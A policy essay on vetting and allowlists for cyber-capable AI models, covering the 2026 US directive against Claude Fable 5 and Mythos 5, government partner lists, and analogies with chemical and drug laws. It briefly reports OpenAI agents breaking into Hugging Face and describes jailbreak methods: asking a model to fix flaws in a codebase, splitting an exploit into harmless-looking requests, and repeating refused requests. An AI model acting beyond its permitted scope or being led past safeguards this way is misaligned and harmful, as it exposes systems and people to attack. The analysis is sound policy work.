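Verification links a person's real identity to what they ask. Anthropic requires individuals to have a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Those records could be unusually valuable to a thief because they may describe flaws that a security team has found but not yet fixed.

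Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that summarise usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this option was not generally available at the start of December. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, which protects their secrets and gives Anthropic less to inspect.

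An attacker may steal an approved account instead of applying for one. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a physical security key, and for GPT-6 Cyber it accepts programmatic requests only from network addresses the customer has listed. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their software access keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys on 15 December 2026. These measures make a stolen password much less useful. They protect less against an employee who shares a logged-in session or a contractor with legitimate access. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through such a contractor.

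Applicants can also be honest when they apply and start misusing their access later. The companies can respond faster than the Select Agent Program, whose approvals last three years, because they can monitor use and withdraw access at any time. But the change is hard to recognise. A penetration tester who starts attacking companies for money without their permission will send much the same requests as before. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but a dishonest tester could falsely confirm this.

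Vetting users can't prevent harm they never intended. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry added risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its user wants. In August, the company was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, though it said GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved. A tester with perfect credentials could face the same problem if her agent strayed into a system she had no permission to test. OpenAI encourages Daybreak users to have risky actions reviewed automatically before the agent takes them, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

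### Testing the programme as well as the model

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, recommends evaluating the risks of trusted access programmes in their own right. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's risk framework classifies models by what they can do and doesn't determine who gets access to them, a gap that such an evaluation could fill. GPT-5.6-Cyber remained below the "Critical" threshold, but the danger it poses also depends on who passes the access checks.

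OpenAI reported that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government bodies that test AI models so that they could examine its capabilities and safeguards. A test of the programme would also have to examine the vetting. As in the 1918 influenza test of DNA suppliers, testers could apply for access with invented firms, borrowed certificates and real but stolen accounts, and count how many get through and how long the company takes to notice. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and such a test would give outsiders an estimate of how much gets past them.

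## The US government's list of approved users in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide whom to admit to their trusted access programmes. But in June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, then exempted a list of organisations it had approved. By July, according to press reports, it wanted to approve both companies' lists of early users.

### The executive order of 2 June

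Ten days before the ban, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a voluntary process for the most capable models:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
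2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government "collaborate" to select trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had favoured large organisations, so a government list could in principle have corrected that bias.

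The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a new or existing law authorising them, and the order cited none. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, it relied on export control law.

### The directive of 12 June

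Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

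The letter didn't explain the danger, but officials had heard about the method Amazon researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they learned of it through Amazon's chief executive. Officials had some reason to act quickly, because they could restore access later if the alarm proved false but could not undo an attack. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a bypass that worked generally would have given any customer abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release.

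Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

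Anthropic then tested how much capability the bypass had added. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban.

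If so, blocking what the researchers had obtained prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could get it elsewhere. The tests can't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have got further with the same method. But the government published no evidence of that, and Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

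### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

The directive was a denylist that barred users by nationality. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone.

Email addresses, payment cards and American driving licences don't show a customer's nationality. Even a foreign passport isn't enough to tell whether a customer was barred, because the export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign nationals. A French engineer with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not.

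Business customers are even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into their internal tools, automated agents and products. Anthropic may see only requests from one corporate account, without knowing which employee or customer is behind each. To comply, it would have had to rely on each company to check its own users.

American citizens therefore lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although the directive did not bar them. The difficulty of checking nationality explains the first few days of the shutdown better than the second week. Some customers, such as defence contractors, already record their employees' citizenship, so Anthropic could perhaps have restored their access sooner. Reddie says that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose.

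The Select Agent Program can enforce its own nationality rule because the FBI checks every applicant. A consumer product that anyone can join with an email address has no comparable check.

Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to address the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the directive did not restrict. Officials probably chose nationality because export controls are designed to limit what foreigners receive.

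### Annex A

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations named in its Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. Anthropic described the named organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

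Annex A turned the denylist into an allowlist. This solved the practical problem of finding out where an organisation's employees came from, because Anthropic now only had to match the organisation's name to its account.

The letter did not mention Fable 5. For four days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, but nobody outside Anthropic could use the safer one.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
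|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations in Annex A |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

Events may have happened in this order because officials had more confidence in the vetted organisations than in Fable's classifiers, or because the negotiations covered one model at a time. The public record doesn't show which.

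The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its revised classifier. Anthropic promised to give government testers more early access to its models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. The government kept some influence over the list after the licence requirement ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it on readmitting other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

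### Is using a model an export?

An export normally leaves the country, but when a user in Paris sends text to Fable 5 and gets text back, the model's weights stay on a company's servers. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat access to the model as an export.

The regulations do recognise one kind of export in which nothing crosses a border. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in Ohio, it makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a model releases anything when it answers a foreigner's question.

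According to the essay, Commerce will probably base its argument on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A competitor that collects enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic had itself complained about Chinese companies doing this on a large scale, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the argument.

On the other side, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. An ordinary Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The essay also compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility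 doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

Commerce could point to distillation as a proven practice, whatever the rules say about object code. That would better justify controls on customers who collect answers in bulk than a ban on a Canadian accountant who asks a few questions a day.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested an alternative, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory doesn't fit the June letter well, because Commerce restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

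The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises a problem with BIS's own record. It cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Companies have relied widely on these opinions. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. They may only want to confirm a power BIS already has, but the old opinions make that reading harder to defend.

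Lawyers also dispute how many people the letter could cover. One of its two legal grounds was a rule against helping military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but says using the rule against every foreign person is unprecedented. The other ground was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law could support a wider restriction, but only if providing access counts as an export.

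Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was still pending, so the episode did not settle whether the department could impose such controls again.

With a published rule, developers would at least know which requirements applied to them. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could set technical thresholds under an existing category for newly controlled items. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's abandoned control on model weights did not cover access to a model through a developer's servers.

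### OpenAI's first twenty customers

On 26 June, the same day as the Annex A letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners.

O'Brien reports that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could just mean that it had told officials who they were. OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders couldn't ask them how they had been chosen or whether officials had turned anyone down.

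OpenAI's position differed from Anthropic's in two ways. It had received a request, with no public sign of a legal order behind it, and it said that Sol did not cross its own threshold for serious cyber risk. OpenAI still complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The restriction was brief, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

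The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such cooperation is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration, and its evidence about OpenAI's motives is circumstantial. OpenAI also justified a phased release by saying it was uncertain what the model could do in combination with other tools. But a company in OpenAI's position would have seen the risk of refusing even without an explicit threat.

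Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing users "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic's case added to these worries because the company was already fighting the government in court. The Pentagon had labelled it a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the ban, said this history made it hard to tell whether the ban was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The restriction on OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and a delay of less than two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale.

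### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order had also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

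Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and helps get patches to the people who need them. It is also supposed to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. This coordination could help with backlogs like the one Glasswing created, but it doesn't supply engineers to write the patches. The official announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), describes only this kind of work and doesn't mention approving users of AI models.

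Three days later, CNBC reported that the clearinghouse would have a second role. Its story, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was now dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says the government must now explicitly approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and would do so through Gold Eagle.

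In reply, a White House official said the government doesn't approve AI releases and described companies' participation as voluntary. This denial is narrow, because the report was about who receives a model early, and a government can control that without formally approving the release. The June order gives officials a role in selecting partners. If a developer declined to submit its list and released its model anyway, the government's response would show whether participation is voluntary.

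The companies' later programmes suggest that officials don't approve every user. Anthropic, for example, describes joint reviews with the government only for its highest tier of cyber access. The government's list probably matters most for models that are not yet public and for the most sensitive work. Such access is still a valuable privilege, as it was for the security companies in Glasswing.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried about the effects of delay. The Next Web quotes him as warning that "The rest of the world won't play by our rules". The Chinese developer Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark doesn't show that K3 was as good at hacking. But if it was close, keeping American models from most American defenders would have given them little extra time.

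### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review process. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the process (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a developer must limit its own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, keep the model in a high-security environment, and log everyone who uses it. These precautions are sensible, given that outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day it was announced. They also mean that the first allowlist for a new model covers the developer's own staff.

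Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting plan said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds than on safety grounds. Open models were generally less capable than the best closed ones, and Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

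But a review before release is most useful for open models because, unlike Fable 5, they can't be shut off with a letter afterwards. The reported exemption would let an American company release an open model with Mythos's abilities without that review, even though a mistake would then be hardest to correct.

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published its tests of hacking ability, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what American officials look for. Those reasons apply much less to the rules for choosing trusted partners, because publishing a requirement such as having secure offices and a role in running a power grid would reveal little.

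Secrecy also gave some companies an advantage over others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the firms that would know the framework's details. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A start-up that doesn't know what the review involves can't easily plan for it or tell its investors how long a release might take. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

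The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

### How to become a trusted partner

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September many companies wanted to join the list, but people outside the administration were confused about the programme. The Federation of American Scientists, which studies science policy, notes that the title of trusted partner has no established criteria. It also criticises the order for having the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

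A regional bank might want to check its systems with a new model before criminals get something similar. If it applied for Anthropic's Red Team Access, it could read what evidence the company accepts and spend a few months getting whatever it lacked. But it wouldn't know whether getting on the government's list requires better security, more specialists or a contact at the Treasury. It may be as trustworthy as a bank on the list, but it has no way to show it.

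The Diffusion Rule's published standards were meant to reward data centre operators for better security. An allowlist with secret criteria can create that incentive only for those who learn the criteria privately.

Outsiders can't check such a list for favouritism either. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But a rejected applicant couldn't tell a fair list from a partisan one, because they see neither the names on the list nor the reasons for the decisions.

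Foreign organisations have even less information to rely on. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before giving them to Britain's AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "Because they’re American companies". The institute had already tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If it gets access later, developers have less time before release to fix the problems it finds.

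### The accord with six companies

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

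On 3 December, the companies and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, with standards for their controls and board reviews due in January. An auditor with enough access could examine how well a company vets its users and whether it catches those who misuse a model. But these commitments concern the companies' own controls and don't set out how the regional bank can get onto the government's list.

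## Which kind of list copes better with novelty, evasion and false positives

None of the seven cases is a pure allowlist or denylist. The table lists the evidence from each that bears most directly on the three tests.

| Case | Novelty | Evasion | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | No American list included horsepox | The anthrax attacker probably had access to a research laboratory or help from someone who did | The program refused only 18 people in 2024, but its rules may slow everyone it approves |
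| DNA orders | Screening tools missed AI-redesigned toxins until an update | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped 1918 influenza fragments to a buyer with a false name | Scientists without an institution struggle to get approval |
| AI chips | Nvidia designed chips that fell below the thresholds | Smugglers relabelled chips, and buyers can hide behind shell companies | Honest Thai buyers have needed a licence since November 2026 |
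| Project Glasswing | Anthropic noticed the model's hacking ability before releasing it | Outsiders reportedly got in through a contractor on the first day | About 200 organisations got in, out of perhaps hundreds of thousands with a need |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic can test its classifiers only on misuse it has thought of | Testers split an exploit into harmless-looking requests | At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology |
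| Verified access | Approved users may find dangerous uses that nobody foresaw | Neither company says how many verified users it has caught misusing access | Lone researchers can't normally reach the top tiers |
| The US government's list | Officials had no rule for access to a model and stretched export law to cover it | The ban on foreigners did not restrict American criminals | Americans lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks |

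### Noticing that something is new

The denylists of items and uses failed to cover new cases, much as Ranum would have predicted. Nobody had thought to list horsepox, or a toxin that still works after its sequence is changed.

An allowlist of users keeps out anyone who hasn't been approved, whatever new use they have in mind, so it seems safer than a denylist. But it protects only what someone has decided to restrict. The US government took nine years to list the first SARS coronavirus as a select agent, and until then nobody needed the Select Agent Program's approval to work with it.

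AI companies likewise tend to release a new model to everyone unless somebody decides otherwise. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because its staff saw what the model could do, and if they had missed this, Anthropic would not have set up Glasswing. An allowlist of users therefore depends on a denylist of models, and if nobody recognises that a model is dangerous, the company releases it to everyone.

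Recognising a dangerous model is still easier than foreseeing every dangerous request. A company releases a limited number of models a year and can test each one for weeks, while its users constantly invent new requests. But testers mostly find the abilities they look for, and those abilities can improve suddenly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest AISI has seen.

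A developer that recognises the danger may also be unable to restrict access. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't admit some users and refuse others, so its main choices are to delay the release, weaken the model or keep the weights private.

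A catch-all clause is the obvious way to cover anything a list omits. Two older laws, one on chemical weapons and one on recreational drugs, show how well such clauses work.

### Novichoks and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, combines a general ban with lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, name the chemicals subject to declarations and inspections.

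*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how this arrangement dealt with Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. The schedules took effect in 1997 and did not change for 23 years, although published accounts had already described Novichoks. In March 2018, somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The same chemical killed a person in a second incident that summer.

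Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to its strictest schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, this was the first time they had modified the treaty, and the negotiations were difficult.

The general ban already covered Novichoks, so using one in Salisbury broke the treaty whether or not a schedule listed it. The schedules mattered for checking compliance. Adding a chemical to the strictest schedule subjects it to particularly stringent declaration and verification rules, according to Costanzi Research, an academic chemistry group. Before 2020, those rules did not apply to unscheduled Novichoks.

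Members tried to make the new entries broad. One proposal described families of molecules instead of single chemicals. Kelle estimates that it covered about 300 billion possible structures, counting only some of the permitted variations. Russia objected that some of these structures might not be very toxic, and proposed a version that covered only seven molecules from the same families. The members adopted the broad version, along with some of Russia's other proposals.

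About ten weeks after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The list covered 300 billion molecules but not this one, which had structural features of two of the new entries without falling under either. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, and this case makes that hard to dispute.

The general ban covered this poisoning too but didn't establish who was responsible. Britain and 44 other members formally put questions to Russia in October 2021. Russia, which denies involvement, quickly sent a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions.

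A ban based on purpose is also hard for officials to apply. Kelle points out that a chemist can compare a molecule with the schedules fairly easily, but many of the people who oversee the treaty's rules aren't chemists. Working out what the owner intends is harder still. The treaty's test of quantity helps identify an army's stockpile, but is much less useful for identifying a dose meant for one person.

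AI companies divide the work similarly between usage policies and classifiers. The general policy covers a new technique immediately, but somebody still has to spot the technique.

### Britain's general ban on psychoactive drugs

Britain had a faster-moving version of the problem with recreational drugs. When the government banned a drug under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, manufacturers could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result as a "legal high". The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 therefore reversed the default by banning the supply of any substance that affects mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Its exemptions, which work as an allowlist of items, cover alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 law.

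The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Six months after the Act took effect, police reported that 31 specialist shops had shut and 332 retailers had stopped selling these drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% (about 244,000 people) to 0.4% (about 143,000), and was still 0.4% a year later.

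The Act probably caused much of the fall, because overall use of other drugs did not drop at the same time. The Home Office could not be certain, since the ban applied everywhere at once and left no comparison group. Police had also closed many shops before the Act came into force.

The people most at risk benefited less. The household survey leaves out prisoners and many homeless people, and use in prisons continued or increased. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for drug reform, called the results an extensive failure, partly because street dealers had taken over from shops. The Home Office reported the same shift but judged that the Act had met most of its main aims. Both assessments are defensible because they emphasise different groups of users.

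The Act did less to stop new drugs from appearing than its supporters had hoped. A British testing programme identified eight new drugs in the year to March 2017, mostly after the ban, and eight in the year before. These numbers are too small to show a trend. Across Europe, the annual count fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, which the EU's drugs agency attributes partly to controls in several countries, including China. The Home Office suggests that manufacturers still had reasons to invent new drugs, because other countries kept their lists and the 1971 law carried heavier penalties than the new one.

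The general ban also led to disputes about what it covered. Some defendants claimed that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine, and others claimed that it wasn't psychoactive. Sellers of synthetic cannabis challenged the laboratory evidence. The courts rejected all these arguments, but the Court of Appeal did not settle whether laughing gas was psychoactive until 2018, two years after the ban began.

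Prosecutors also need a laboratory to match a seized substance to a reference sample. If the compound is new, somebody first has to test whether it is psychoactive. So in practice, enforcement still depends partly on a list of known substances.

These problems seem to have caused legitimate users little trouble. The Home Office knew of no evidence that the Act had harmed exempted trade, health care or research. But the ban is very wide. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* notes that it covers a substance regardless of its potential for harm.

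Ministers kept using the old list for the drugs that worried them most. They added 29 in June 2017, and in November 2023 they added laughing gas, whose use the 2016 ban had apparently not reduced. A catch-all clause is probably most useful when it applies to a new drug immediately, with milder penalties, while experts decide whether the drug belongs on the stricter list.

The ban worked best against shops, because police knew where they were and the owners had a business to lose. DNA suppliers and AI companies are in a similar position. Someone running a downloaded model at home is more like a street dealer, and a broader definition of misuse won't make them easier to find.

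### Disguise and borrowing

People evade lists mainly by disguising something forbidden as something permitted, for example with a jailbreak, a redesigned toxin or a false label on a chip. The other main way is to borrow the access of an approved person or organisation, as the forum users reportedly did with Mythos Preview. Denylists are more vulnerable to disguise and allowlists to borrowed access, although an attacker can also use a false identity to get onto an allowlist.

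Disguise is usually easier to detect, because the evidence is in the request or the item itself. An AI company can keep its users' requests, search them again when it learns of a new trick, and train a classifier to recognise that trick. A DNA supplier can screen old orders again with better software.

Requests from a borrowed account may look exactly like those its owner would send, so the company has to rely on other clues, such as an unfamiliar location, a sudden rise in use or a tip. The public learned about the forum users from a news report, and in the anthrax case nearly seven years passed after the letters before prosecutors were preparing charges.

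Account borrowing is much easier to stop than disguised requests once someone notices it. The company can close the account in minutes and affect hardly anyone else, but to stop disguised requests, it has to change a rule that applies to everyone. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Jailbreaks can also spread quickly because anyone who learns one can use it, whereas a login shared by hundreds of strangers is likely to attract attention.

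Which is worse therefore depends largely on how quickly the company detects the misuse. Suppose 500 people use a jailbreak for four days before the company fixes it, or 2,000 person-days. A group of five using a stolen account would need 400 days to match that. If approved access made each of them ten times as effective, they would need only 40. With these invented numbers, the allowlist does better if the company usually finds stolen accounts within a few weeks, and worse if it takes months.

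All of this assumes that the company can take access back. Cancelling a laboratory's registration doesn't recover a missing vial, and a data centre added to the Entity List keeps the chips it already has. An allowlist works better for a model on a company's own servers than for vials or chips, because the company can immediately cut off a user, who has no copy of the model. The company would lose that advantage if an approved partner or an insider could copy the weights.

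### Many small refusals or complete exclusion

Suppose a denylist removes 2% of a model's value for each of a million users, while an allowlist removes all of it for 20,000 people and none for the rest. The total loss is the same, but the two affected groups have very different chances of getting the decision changed.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model. She can rephrase the question, complain or switch to another provider. After widespread complaints about the biology blocks, Anthropic cut them by about 85% within two months.

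Saltzer and Schroeder's point about complaints is therefore reversed for AI models. A denylist produces a larger number of useful complaints, because the people it blocks are already customers and can see what they are missing. This only works if the company tells them they are being blocked, which Anthropic at first didn't do with Fable 5's limits on AI research.

Small refusals can also add up until some people can barely use a model. In SecureBio's November test, Claude Opus 5.5 still refused about 43% of harmless biology prompts, many of them on sensitive subjects. A virologist could find the model almost useless, even though a programmer might never notice the refusals.

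People outside an allowlist often have nothing specific to contest, either because nobody formally refused them, as with Glasswing, or because the criteria are secret, as with the US government's list. Applicants rejected by the verified access programmes can usually reapply, but they may not learn why they were rejected.

An allowlist operator who gave reasons, set deadlines and heard appeals would handle mistakes better than a denylist operator who ignored complaints. But somebody has to set up and pay for those procedures, whereas a company that blocks its own customers hears from them anyway.

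Excluded users may also stop seeking access and switch to other models. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push other countries towards open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A hospital that switches to one of these models gets some of the benefit that the allowlist denied it. An attacker can switch too, and then neither kind of list applies.

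### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

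Safeguards did little to hinder the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model in the test, sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned that these results could not show whether open models would soon match the large jump made in April. At first, it seemed they might not. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, on writing working exploits for known flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

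Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was much closer a month later. In the company's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 84.5% on finding flaws in source code, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was still well behind on exploiting them, at 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. The closed models had therefore kept more of their lead in exploiting flaws, which is the more dangerous skill to share because defenders need to find flaws but have less need to write polished attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 that far behind on a combined measure from the research group Epoch AI.

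Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

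Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before the open model. The open model appeared seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a slightly shorter lag than the eight months Ee and Kraprayoon estimated.

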